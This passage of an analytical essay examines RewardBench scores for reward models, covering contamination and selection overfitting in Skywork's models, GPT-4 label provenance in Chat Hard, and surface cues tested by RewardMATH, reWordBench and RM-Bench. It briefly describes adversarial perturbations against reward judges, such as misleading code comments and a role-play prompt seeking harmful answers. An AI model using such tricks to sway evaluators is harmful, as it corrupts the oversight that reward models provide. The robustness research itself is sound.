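The overlap might not have helped because a judge has to choose between two particular answers, and having seen the prompt in training does not reveal which answer is labeled better. The Magpie Ultra pairs had their own answers and labels. Math and code are partial exceptions, since a correct solution in the training data could reveal what a correct solution in the test looks like. But the test's math and code pairs are in the Reasoning category, and scores there went up.

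The cause of the higher scores is much less certain, because the retraining changed more than the overlap. Liu and colleagues added early stopping, which ends training according to accuracy on held-out data, and this alone could raise scores by half a point. They also removed nearly a fifth of Magpie Ultra, the dataset in which Chen and colleagues later found a marker that separates rejected from chosen answers. Removing some of those flawed pairs might help regardless of their prompts. Liu and colleagues retrained only one model of each size, so ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the higher scores, and it would fit with Chat Hard scores moving in opposite directions.

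Version 0.2 still contained 460 of the original 673 matches. Liu and colleagues briefly mention a more informative experiment, in which they removed every pair with a matched prompt, retrained, and got virtually identical results, though they give no figures. Removing those pairs could not undo any earlier exposure the base models had to the prompts. If Meta trained the 405B model on these prompts, it may well have trained the 8B model on them too.

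The evidence suggests that the Magpie overlap contributed little to the score of 93.8. The only hints of an effect are the seven pairs that the 27B model lost in Chat Hard and the four that the 8B model lost in Chat. It would help to know whether these were among the matched pairs, but Liu and colleagues did not report results for individual pairs.

natolambert added a flag to the leaderboard for models known to have used the original collection. Ai2's next benchmark avoids recycled prompts, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *RewardBench 2*, built it on new ones written by people.

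### Raising the score without copying anything

A developer can overfit to a public test even if the training data contains no test items, by trying several versions of the data, scoring each on the test and keeping the best. Part of any difference between two versions' scores is luck on the test's 2,985 pairs, so choosing the higher score tends to favor the luckier version.

Suppose two versions are equally good and chance moves each one's score by a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The higher score will on average be $0.2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.11 points, above the true value. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring version in ten such choices, about sources, filters and training settings, gains about 1.1 points if the effects are independent and add up. None of this gain would carry over to a fresh set of pairs, but it is most of the difference between Skywork's 93.8 and the 95.1 that led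 the leaderboard at the end of 2024.

Selection can also produce a real but narrow improvement. A developer who sees that a certain kind of training pair raises the Chat Hard score will add more of it, and the model will become better at pairs built like those in LLMBar. It would probably also do well on new pairs of the same design, but it may not become a better judge of ordinary answers. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) warns of explicit and implicit overfitting to fixed public test sets, and proposes drawing new test cases from a large pool, choosing those on which two reward models disagree most.

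Skywork's unreleased models from 2024 show how hard these possibilities are to separate. The further filtering raised the 27B model's score to 96.3 and the 8B model's from 92.5 to 94.9. The extra Magpie pairs then raised the scores to 96.8 and 95.5. Both sizes gained about two and a half points from the filtering, so a fluke in one training run is unlikely to explain the gains. But either better labels or a closer fit to RewardBench could produce this pattern, and Liu and colleagues could not tell which was responsible. They held the models back for further testing in their own RLHF work.

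The evidence on selection is mixed for the second series. Liu and colleagues filtered their data with a reward model that they chose for its accuracy on their own human-checked pairs. This is good practice, but they also tracked average benchmark scores throughout the project. They suggest that other developers watch these scores and stop when another million curated pairs adds less than, for example, 0.3 points. A developer who does this uses the tests to decide what goes into the training data.

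The experimental model that scored 97.8 depends most on such a decision. Its extra training data consists of discarded pairs with their answers swapped, and Liu and colleagues describe the resulting improvement as purely empirical. In a random sample of swapped pairs, people agreed with the new order 92 percent of the time, so the labels were hardly arbitrary. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the budget to verify these pairs rigorously.

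### Zhilin Wang's test of the 40M model

Wang published his doubts in July 2025, soon after the second Skywork series came out. He builds competing reward models at NVIDIA and was lead author on the Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward paper, so he had an interest in the outcome. But his test used public models and a public benchmark, so anyone can repeat it.

He was suspicious for three reasons. The 40M model had made large gains on seven benchmarks at once, although results on some of them barely correlate. Skywork had not released the training data. An 8-billion-parameter model that scores an answer in one step roughly matched OpenAI's o3-mini on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, even though o3-mini could reason at length.

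Wang's argument that contamination might involve the base model is also weaker than it looks. He based it on Llama 3.1 8B doing much better than Qwen3 8B after training on what he called the same data, with gaps of 13.4 points on RM-Bench, another reward model benchmark, and 10 on JudgeBench. But those figures match the 40M model, which had the extra swapped pairs. With the same data, the scores that Liu and colleagues published differ by 10.2 and 6.6 points. A model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B also beat the Qwen3 model by 3.5 points on average, so Llama was not the only base model to do better than Qwen3.

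Since he could not inspect the data, Wang looked for an indirect sign of overfitting. JudgeBench has 154 knowledge pairs made from multiple-choice questions. Each prompt ends with an instruction to write the letter of the answer five times in a row, such as KKKKK. The repetition makes the answer easy for a program to extract, but it has no bearing on which answer is correct. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers, and scored five Skywork models again:

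| Skywork model | Original accuracy | After deletion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First series, Llama 3.1 8B, v0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| First series, Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The 40M model lost 21 pairs, and the others lost between seven and nine. It had been nine pairs ahead of the V2 model with the same base and finished five pairs behind it. Wang's original accuracies are within two points of the ones Liu and colleagues reported for the V2 models on these questions, so he was probably running the models correctly.

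Wang reasoned that a model without overfitting should score the same before and after the deletion. The v0.1 model casts doubt on this, because it lost 5.5 points even though it came out in September 2024, about a month before JudgeBench. A drop of about 5 points therefore seems to be a side effect of the edit, perhaps because the repeated letters make an answer's conclusion easier to read. That side effect would not explain the further 8 points or so that only the 40M model lost. With 154 pairs, chance could account for some of that gap, and Wang did not report how many verdicts changed in each direction.

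The extra loss is good evidence that the 40M model relied on the JudgeBench format more than its sibling models did. Its training data may have contained JudgeBench items or paraphrases of them, but pairs from other sources with the same five-letter instruction could have had the same effect. Wang called the test imperfect and concluded only that the model "possibly (but not definitively)" had benchmark data in its training set.

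All of this concerns JudgeBench. Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on RewardBench, where the 40M model leads the closest model in its family by 1.4 points, 97.8 to 96.4. Wang's result is a reason to distrust that margin, but it does not measure how much of it is real. However, the 40M model also scored 86.5 on RewardBench 2, 4.4 points above the best model from another developer. Copied test items are unlikely to explain that lead, because RewardBench 2 became public only in June 2025, weeks before the model's release.

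Skywork does not seem to have responded publicly to the JudgeBench test, but a later version of its paper describes a stricter search for overlap. The original 2024 script compared only prompts. In the new search, Liu and colleagues looked for shared runs of 5 to 13 words in prompts and answers together, then used a large Qwen3 model to identify harmless matches. They report that none of the newly found samples was real contamination. The new search covers copied answers, but a thorough paraphrase would still go undetected, and outsiders cannot repeat the search without the data.

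Wang had also objected that Skywork never used the new models to train a chatbot. The later version includes such an experiment and a comparison against fresh human judgments. Liu and colleagues ran both with the model that scores 96.4 on RewardBench, but not with the one that scores 97.8.

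## GPT-4 labels and close calls in Chat Hard (October 2024)

Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward took the lead on 1 October 2024 despite scoring only 85.7 in Chat Hard, against 91.4 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. Wang and colleagues, who built the NVIDIA model, attributed this gap to the labels. They said that GPT-4 labelled which answer was better in 176 of the 456 Chat Hard pairs, and that Skywork's model did well on those pairs because its training data also contained GPT-4's judgments. They concluded that the two models are about equally good in Chat Hard after accounting for this bias.

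Wang and colleagues had a reason to favor that conclusion, because Chat Hard was the only category in which their model scored below Skywork's. They looked for an explanation after seeing the result. But they published the scores for each source set, and the papers on those sets describe the labeling in detail, so readers can check the claim.

### Where the 26 pairs are

NVIDIA's model won 26 fewer Chat Hard pairs than Skywork's. The next table shows where the difference arose, using Wang and colleagues' percentages for the six source sets. Its third column gives their view of where the labels came from.

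| Source set | Pairs | Labels, in NVIDIA's account | NVIDIA's model | Skywork's model | Difference in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | People | 95.0 | 96.0 | 1 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | People | 88.8 | 89.6 | 1 |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | People | 76.1 | 78.3 | 1 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 | 10 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 | 9 |
| MT Bench Hard | 37 | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 | 4 |

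The split is striking. Skywork's model is only 3 pairs ahead in the 280 pairs supposedly labeled by people, and 23 pairs ahead in the other 176. Counting only the 280 pairs in the Chat Hard score changes the overall averages to

$$\frac{97.5+88.9+95.1+98.1}{4}=94.9 \quad\text{(NVIDIA)},\qquad \frac{95.8+90.0+91.9+96.1}{4}=93.5 \quad\text{(Skywork)}$$

NVIDIA's lead grows from 0.3 points to about 1.5. Counting only the other 176 pairs puts Skywork ahead by about the same amount:

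| Chat Hard pairs counted | NVIDIA, Chat Hard | Skywork, Chat Hard | NVIDIA, average | Skywork, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 456 | 85.7 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| The 280 said to have human labels | 88.9 | 90.0 | 94.9 | 93.5 |
| The 176 said to have GPT-4 labels | 80.7 | 93.8 | 92.8 | 94.4 |
| The 419 from LLMBar | 86.6 | 91.9 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

So the top-ranked model depends on the choice between these two groups of pairs, which together make up less than a sixth of RewardBench. The last row matters because NVIDIA is wrong about the labels in two of the three sets it attributes to GPT-4.

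### Who labeled LLMBar

Five of the six source sets make up all of LLMBar, a benchmark for generative judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the benchmark was built. In LLMBar, the better answer is the one that follows the prompt, whatever its style.

LLMBar Natural consists of pairs sampled from existing preference collections. The pairs were checked one by one, and any with a wrong label or no objective winner were repaired or discarded. In one discarded pair, the prompt was a request for a single yes-or-no question, and the two answers were questions about lunch and about a meeting. The original collection labeled the lunch question as better, which could only have been a matter of taste.

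In the four sets designed to mislead judges, how each pair was built determines its label. The chosen answer responds to the prompt, and the rejected one usually does not. For Neighbor, a program found a similar prompt in a dataset, and the dataset's answer to that prompt became the rejected one. For GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote off-topic prompts, and ChatGPT's answers to them became the rejected ones. For GPTOut, GPT-4 wrote the unhelpful answers itself.

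Zeng and colleagues then filtered the candidates with four ChatGPT-based judges, each of which saw the two answers in both orders. They dropped a pair as too easy if most of the eight verdicts agreed with the intended label. A filter like this also tends to keep mislabeled pairs, since a competent judge will disagree with a wrong label. For example, one candidate prompt asked for the surface area of a cube with side 4. A small language model had supplied the intended better answer, 144, and the pair passed the filter. Zeng and colleagues noticed the mistake when checking the pair and changed the answer to 96.

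They did this manual check for every pair, including those in GPTInst and GPTOut. So GPT-4 supplied prompts or answers for these 139 pairs but did not decide which answer was better. Neighbor, which Wang and colleagues count as human-labeled, went through the same procedure as GPTInst.

GPT-4's own results confirm this. If its verdicts had been the labels, a GPT-4 judge should reproduce nearly all of them. Zeng and colleagues tested one with nine prompting methods:

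| Source set | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, best prompt for the set | Skywork's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Natural | 93.5 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 64.2 | 85.4 | 89.6 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 76.6 | 89.7 | 97.8 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 76.6 | 79.8 | 91.5 |
| LLMBar Manual | 75.0 | 84.8 | 78.3 |

With a plain prompt, GPT-4's judgments differed from the labels in nearly a quarter of the GPTInst and GPTOut pairs. Later versions of GPT-4 did no better on Chat Hard as a whole. Lambert and colleagues report a score of 75.4 for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, ten points below NVIDIA's model.

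This leaves MT Bench Hard as the only set in which GPT-4's judgment determined the labels. It accounts for 4 of the 26 pairs, and people checked the sets containing the other 22. Leaving out only MT Bench Hard, as in the last row of the averages above, increases NVIDIA's lead from 0.3 points to 0.4.

### GPT-4's verdicts or practice with misleading answers

The labels do not explain Skywork's advantage in GPTInst and GPTOut, but Skywork's training data still might. Wang and colleagues pointed to OffsetBias, one of the sources in the Skywork collection, because GPT-4 had judged its pairs. OffsetBias may instead have taught the model a useful skill, because its rejected answers look good but contain deliberate flaws. Any benefit from the dataset would fit both explanations, because the same pairs contain the GPT-4 verdicts and the flawed answers.

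A model that had only learned to copy GPT-4's verdicts would be unlikely to agree with the LLMBar labels much more often than GPT-4 does. Skywork's model agreed with them more often than GPT-4 did even with its best prompt, by 8 points in GPTInst and nearly 12 in GPTOut. Copying can't be ruled out entirely, since a model trained on many noisy verdicts can average out some of the noise, but these gaps are large.

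Starling-RM-34B was trained on Nectar, a collection of answers ranked by GPT-4. Lambert and colleagues report that it scored 91.9 percent in MT Bench Hard, better than either of the later leaders, and 76.6 percent in GPTOut, but only 39.1 percent in GPTInst, well below chance. Learning from GPT-4's rankings was therefore not enough to do well in all three disputed sets. This is what one would expect if training on GPT-4's preferences helps a reward model match GPT-4's labels but does little to stop it from preferring a good answer to the wrong question.

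*OffsetBias* (Park et al., 2024), which introduced the dataset, provides direct evidence for the skill explanation. Park and colleagues tested generative judges on EvalBiasBench, whose pairs target six known biases, including the preference for longer answers. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 51.2 percent without further training, 66.3 after training on a base mixture, and 85.0 when the training also included OffsetBias. Accuracy was higher for all six biases with OffsetBias than with the base mixture alone.

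That is a large gain, but Park and colleagues designed the training data and the test around the same biases, so the gain is little evidence of how judges handle other kinds of misleading answers. The evidence is also weaker for reward models, the type of judge that Skywork built. The one reward model in these results that used OffsetBias data scored 77.5, only 2.5 points more than RM-Mistral-7B, which did not use it.

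The Chat Hard scores suggest that OffsetBias did not teach Skywork's model to recognize misleading answers of every kind. If it had, the model should also have clearly outperformed NVIDIA's in Neighbor and Manual, but it judged only one more pair correctly in each. In Manual, where people devised the misleading answers, it was right on 78.3 percent of the pairs, 6.5 points below GPT-4 with the best prompt.

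A narrower explanation fits better, namely that Skywork's model may have learned to recognize the kind of misleading pair that GPT-4 helps to produce. Zeng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's alternative prompts follow consistent patterns, usually replacing a phrase with a related one. For example, GPT-4 turned a question about starting a conversation with a stranger into one about ending it politely. They found these prompts less varied than the ones in Neighbor. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also wrote many of the answers in OffsetBias, so a model trained on it would have been trained on similar material.

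On this reading, Wang and colleagues were right to suspect GPT-4's influence, but it came through the traps rather than the labels. The correct answers on the 19 extra pairs in GPTInst and GPTOut would then reflect a real ability, though it may not extend far beyond traps of this design. The evidence is circumstantial, because the two models also differ in base model, size and nearly all of their training data. Retraining Skywork's model with human labels on the OffsetBias pairs would test the role of GPT-4's verdicts, and retraining it without those pairs would show how much the pairs contributed. Neither result has been published.

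### What expert agreement implies for LLMBar scores

Some labels remain uncertain even after human checking. Zeng and colleagues drew 80 pairs at random and gave each to two team members who had not helped curate the pairs and did not know the labels. The two agreed on 18 of the 20 pairs from Natural and 57 of the 60 from the other four sets, or 94 percent overall.

It would be easy to read this as a ceiling of 94 percent on any judge's score, but the ceiling depends on why the experts disagreed. Suppose first that every pair has a clear winner and that each expert picks the wrong answer with probability $e$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

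$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = \frac{75}{80}$$

which gives $e \approx 0.03$. Each expert would be right about 97 percent of the time. If the labels are as reliable as one such expert, a perfect judge would also score about 97 percent. The ceiling is lower if the disagreements all came from ambiguous pairs, where each expert might as well toss a coin. Two coin tosses differ only half the time, so five disagreements in 80 pairs would mean that about 12.5 percent of the pairs are ambiguous. If the labels on those pairs are just as arbitrary, a perfect judge loses half of them and scores about 94 percent.

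Some of Zeng and colleagues' example pairs look debatable. In one from GPTOut, the user asks for a nickname. The chosen answer first asks for an interesting fact about the user, and the rejected answer proposes "Nickname". Zeng and colleagues reason that nobody would accept "Nickname" as a real nickname, while asking for more information moves the task forward. That is sensible, but a user might also object that the chosen answer contains no nickname.

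Over all 419 LLMBar pairs, a perfect judge would be marked wrong on about 13 if the experts made mistakes and about 26 if the pairs were ambiguous. Skywork's model got 34 wrong and NVIDIA's got 56, so both probably made some real mistakes. If the model that scored 97.8 in 2025 matched the best earlier scores in the other categories, it made only 11 errors in all of Chat Hard, fewer than either estimate for LLMBar alone. That would suggest it had learned something about these labels beyond which answers are better. But both estimates rest on five disagreements in 80 pairs, and the true number for a perfect judge could be anywhere from about 4 to nearly 60. The labels may also be more reliable than a single expert's choice, because the people who curated the pairs could rewrite the doubtful ones.

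### Near ties in MT Bench Hard

The weakest labels in Chat Hard are in MT Bench Hard. Its prompts come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4 scored each answer separately, out of 10. The hard set pairs answers that scored 7 or 8 with answers that scored 5 or 6, so a label can depend on a single point. Zheng and colleagues warned that grading answers one at a time may miss subtle differences between them.

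GPT-3.5, Alpaca 13B and several other chatbots supplied both chosen and rejected answers, so a chatbot's name alone does not show which answer was chosen. GPT-4 supplied none of the answers, so it could not have favored its own writing in these pairs.

Lambert and colleagues checked the pairs by hand and removed clear mistakes. In one removed pair, the prompt asks the chatbot to play Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man*, and to skip the introduction. GPT-4 had scored an answer that opens by introducing itself as "Iron Man AI" above a short reply in character. Manual checking can catch an error this plain, but it is less useful when both answers are mediocre in different ways, which is common among answers rated between 5 and 8.

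Zheng and colleagues also measured how often 58 human judges, mostly graduate students, agreed about MT-Bench answers. On the first part of the questions, two judges gave the same verdict 63 percent of the time when ties were included and 81 percent when they were excluded. Zeng and colleagues compare the 63 percent with a chance level of 50 percent, but chance is 33 percent with three possible verdicts, so their comparison understates how well the judges agreed.

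GPT-4's separate scores, converted into preferences, matched people's choices 85 percent of the time, excluding ties. Agreement approached 100 percent when one chatbot was much better than the other, and fell to about 70 percent when they were closely matched. The lower figure is probably the better guide to MT Bench Hard, but only a rough one, because two similar chatbots can still give very different answers to a particular question.

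If people agree with GPT-4 on 70 to 85 percent of these pairs, a judge that always agreed with people would score between 26 and 31 out of 37. NVIDIA's model scored 28, Skywork's scored 32 and Starling-RM-34B scored 34. Ai2 removed clear mistakes, which should have raised the rate of human agreement somewhat. Even so, a score of 34 may reflect familiarity with GPT-4's preferences as much as good judgment. This is the only set where NVIDIA's explanation is convincing.

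Many of the disputed labels are probably not strictly wrong. When people disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning. People called the reasoning reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34 percent. Some may have deferred to a fluent argument, but the result also fits pairs in which either answer is defensible.

Such pairs were common in NVIDIA's own data collection. Wang and colleagues gave annotators no option to declare a tie. They describe agreement between annotators as moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more heavily). In 22 percent of the samples, the votes averaged out to no preference. When the two answers had received equal helpfulness ratings, annotators showed a consistent preference in only 45.5 percent of cases.

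Wang and colleagues discarded the undecided samples before training, so their model learned mainly from comparisons that people could settle. The pairs in MT Bench Hard are close by design, and the answer key is based on GPT-4's scores. Each pair is worth 0.055 points in the final average, so a judge that followed people's preferences and was marked wrong on 6 to 11 pairs would lose 0.3 to 0.6 points, compared with NVIDIA's 0.3-point lead over Skywork.

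## Surface cues that make pairs easy, and tests that remove them (October 2024 to 2026)

GPT-4's debatable labels in MT Bench Hard can lower a good judge's score. RewardBench's pairs also contain surface cues, features that go with the chosen answer without making it better, and these can inflate a judge's score. The clearest examples are in PRM Math, the 447 math pairs that make up half of the Reasoning score.

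### How a judge can win without checking the math

In PRM Math, a person wrote each chosen solution and GPT-4 wrote each rejected one. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed in *reWordBench* that the chosen solution always puts its final answer in a box (LaTeX's `\boxed{}`), while the rejected one always puts it after the heading "# Answer". In one example, which asks for an angle in a triangle, the chosen solution ends with 76 in a box and the rejected one ends with "# Answer" and 90. A program that only looked for the box would get all 447 pairs right. If it guessed at random on the rest of RewardBench, its expected score would be about 56 percent instead of 50.

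Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, objected that the chosen and rejected solutions in PRM Math look different, since people often skip steps that a language model writes out. The chosen solution therefore tends to be shorter. This should hurt a judge that prefers long, complete answers, so surface cues can lower a score as well as raise it.

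A reward model's scores may depend little on the problem itself. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question barely affected how reward models ranked solutions, while removing reasoning steps affected the rankings strongly. The models seemed to be scoring whether a solution is internally consistent.

In Chat, most AlpacaEval pairs set a stronger model against a weaker one, so anything typical of the stronger model's writing helps identify the chosen answer. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) criticized this design in *RM-Bench* because a judge could learn the style of powerful models instead of looking for mistakes. AlpacaEval Length matches the answers' average lengths, which removes only the length cue.

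In Safety, refusals use recognizable stock phrases. A judge that always preferred the refusal would get 490 of the 740 pairs (66 percent) right but miss all 250 in XSTest Should Respond. A Safety score above 90 therefore requires telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

Judges that write out their reasoning can also reach the right verdict by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared the verdicts of generative judges with their written critiques on pairs from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3. Correct verdicts came with flawed critiques 26 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. This mismatch was very rare when models solved math problems, because flawed reasoning seldom leads to the right number, whereas it often leads to the right verdict when there are only two answers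 to choose from.

### RewardMATH: one correct solution against nine wrong ones

Kim and colleagues built RewardMATH from MATH500, a collection of competition problems that PRM Math also draws on. GPT-4 rewrote the correct solution to each problem, which removes the contrast between human and machine writing. Each problem also has nine wrong solutions, which come from a pool of 14 language models. A judge is counted as correct only if it scores the correct solution above all nine others, so random guessing would score 10 percent, instead of the 50 percent it scores on pairs.

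*AceMath* (2024), which introduced a family of math models, lists scores on both tests. The text after the table explains how the last column is calculated.

| Judge | PRM Math | RewardMATH | Lowest RewardMATH score if accuracy per comparison stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | 98.7 | 20.5 | 88 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 22.2 | 72 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 95.1 | 34.0 | 56 |
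| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9 | 37.3 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0 | 68.5 | 64 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1 | 68.9 | 74 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5 | 51.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 72.5 | 26.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.7 | 15.3 | 0 |

Most general reward models fell from about 95 percent or more to somewhere between 20 and 37. Part of that fall is arithmetic, because one high-scoring wrong solution is enough to lose the problem. Suppose a judge picks the correct solution with probability $p$ in a comparison with any single wrong one. It makes the most trouble for itself if its errors all fall on different problems, so its RewardMATH score is at least

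$$1 - 9\,(1-p)$$

For Skywork's model, $p = 0.969$ gives an accuracy of at least 72 percent. So extra candidates can explain at most 25 points of its 75-point fall, and at least 50 must come from lower accuracy on each comparison.

The effect of the extra candidates is probably smaller. If the judge's scores for correct and wrong solutions follow bell curves of equal width, a judge that is right in 96.9 percent of single comparisons would score 84 percent on RewardMATH. The observed score of 22 percent would correspond to being right in only 66 percent of single comparisons.

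The missing cue may not fully explain this lower accuracy. The wrong solutions also changed, and mistakes from 14 models may be harder to spot than those in PRM Math. On the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim and colleagues describe an experiment that mixed the solutions and designs of the two benchmarks. They concluded that the similarity between correct and wrong solutions and the number of comparisons both matter. RewardMATH may also have a cue of its own, because GPT-4 wrote every correct solution and a judge that favors GPT-4's style could score higher.

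The results show that a high PRM Math score is weak evidence of a judge's ability in math. ArmoRM has the highest PRM Math score in the table but one of the lowest on RewardMATH, while Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B scores lower than ArmoRM on PRM Math and more than three times as high on RewardMATH. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, which scores solutions step by step, looks weak on PRM Math but beats every general reward model on RewardMATH. *AceMath* suggests that it does poorly on PRM Math because the human solutions contain too few steps for it. The same preference for complete solutions could explain why GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored barely above 70 on PRM Math.

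Kim and colleagues found that most other generative judges scored close to zero on RewardMATH when they rated solutions one at a time, largely because they gave every solution the same rating. A tie counts as a loss, so a score near zero here means that the judge failed to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, not that it preferred the wrong ones.

### reWordBench: the same pairs in different words

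Wu and colleagues tested the effect of answer format directly by moving the box to the wrong solution and the "# Answer" heading to the correct one, without changing the mathematics. The accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from 95 percent to 73 percent, which means it judged about 100 fewer pairs correctly.

A swap reverses the format cue instead of removing it, so 73 percent understates the judge's accuracy without the cue. If the cue affects its verdicts equally in both directions, that accuracy would be about 84 percent, halfway between its scores before and after the swap. The judge seems to use the format a good deal but also to recognize many correct solutions.

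The swap affected other judges differently. InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 94 percent before it and 95 percent after, so it evidently did not rely on the format. It still scored only 34 percent on RewardMATH, a weakness that must have another cause, such as the human writing style or easier mistakes in PRM Math.

The format swap is one of 28 changes in reWordBench, all meant to preserve the correct ranking. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks around both answers. Others imitate noise in ordinary text, such as typos, paraphrases and speech recognition mistakes. The rest target code, math or safety. Wu and colleagues applied them to RewardBench pairs and tested seven reward models and three generative judges from the top of the leaderboard in December 2024. The table gives accuracy before and after some of the changes.

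| Change | Skywork-Reward-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Critic-70B | Self-taught Evaluator (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the math answer formats | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 | 84 → 79 |
| Typing errors from neighboring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 | 91 → 85 |
| Text to speech and back | 91 → 77 | 88 → 75 | 92 → 82 | 91 → 81 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 | 91 → 59 |
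| "# bad" after correct code, "# good" after wrong code | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 63 |
| A role-play prompt asking for harmful answers | 91 → 90 | 87 → 32 | 92 → 89 | 91 → 8 |

The drops mean very different things. The false comments in the code are an attack that might also fool a hurried human reviewer. A person wouldn't notice the look-alike letters, but the model receives them as unfamiliar symbols. Paraphrasing is closer to normal use, and it lowered the score of Skywork's 8B model from 91 to 75. But Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. In Chat Hard, where a single phrase can decide which answer follows the prompt, a loose paraphrase could change which answer should rank higher.

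The last row separates two generative judges that look equally good on the original Safety pairs. Skywork-Critic-70B still preferred refusals, while Meta's Self-taught Evaluator chose the harmful answer more than nine times in ten. But Wu and colleagues did not apply these prompts to XSTest Should Respond, so a judge that always preferred refusals would have passed.

Wu and colleagues' results for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 look unreliable. They measured 79 percent accuracy on all the unchanged pairs, but the model's published category scores are all 89.9 or higher, so no average of them could be 79. The model probably ran under different conditions in the two evaluations, which makes its drops in accuracy hard to interpret. The 8B model's accuracy of 91 percent on the unchanged pairs is much closer to its published scores.

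reWordBench keeps RewardBench's labels, so a label that was already wrong is still wrong after the change, and old label noise alone does not explain the drops. The drops show that some of the leading models' correct verdicts depended on wording or format. They do not give a corrected RewardBench score, because their size depends on which of the 28 changes a reader considers fair.

### Training on paraphrases

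Wu and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They used Llama 3 70B to paraphrase every answer in the HelpSteer2 training data, then trained a reward model to predict the human rating $s$ while giving the answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ similar scores. For each answer, training minimizes

$$(r(x,y) - s)^2 + 10\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

The second term penalizes any difference between the two scores.

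| Category | Standard, original pairs | Standard, changed pairs | With paraphrase term, original pairs | With paraphrase term, changed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |
| Average | 83.9 | 68.4 | 80.2 | 70.6 |

The average drop shrank from 15.5 points to 9.6, but more than half of that reduction came from the new model scoring 3.7 points lower on the original pairs. Its accuracy on the changed pairs rose by only 2.2 points on average, and it fell in Safety. Wu and colleagues suggest that HelpSteer2 contains too little safety data for the method to help there.

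The gain extended beyond paraphrasing. Training used no swapped formats, typing errors or code comments, yet the average drop under changes other than paraphrasing shrank in all four categories. In another experiment, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to the same prompts. Llama 3 70B, which had also written the training paraphrases, acted as judge and preferred the new model's picks in up to 59 percent of cases, a modest advantage.

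A developer choosing between these two reward models by RewardBench score would pick the standard one, which is 3.7 points ahead. That would be the wrong choice if the changed pairs are closer to what a reward model has to score in practice.

### RM-Bench: correct answers in a plain style

RM-Bench tests whether judges prefer a good answer to a well-presented one. It takes its prompts from many of the same sources as RewardBench, including HumanEvalPack for code and XSTest for safety, but replaces the answers. GPT-4o wrote both answers to most prompts, so a judge cannot choose correctly just by recognizing the stronger model. For chat, Liu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o insert factual errors into the rejected answers. For math and code, they sampled several solutions and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For harmful prompts, however, a Llama model without safety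 training wrote the rejected answers.

Each answer comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The judge compares every version of the chosen answer with every version of the rejected one, which makes nine comparisons. Three are easy because the chosen answer has the more elaborate style, three are normal because the styles match, and three are hard because the rejected answer is more elaborate. In chat, the hardest comparison pairs a correct answer of about 40 tokens with a wrong one of nearly 490.

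| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 | 69.0 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
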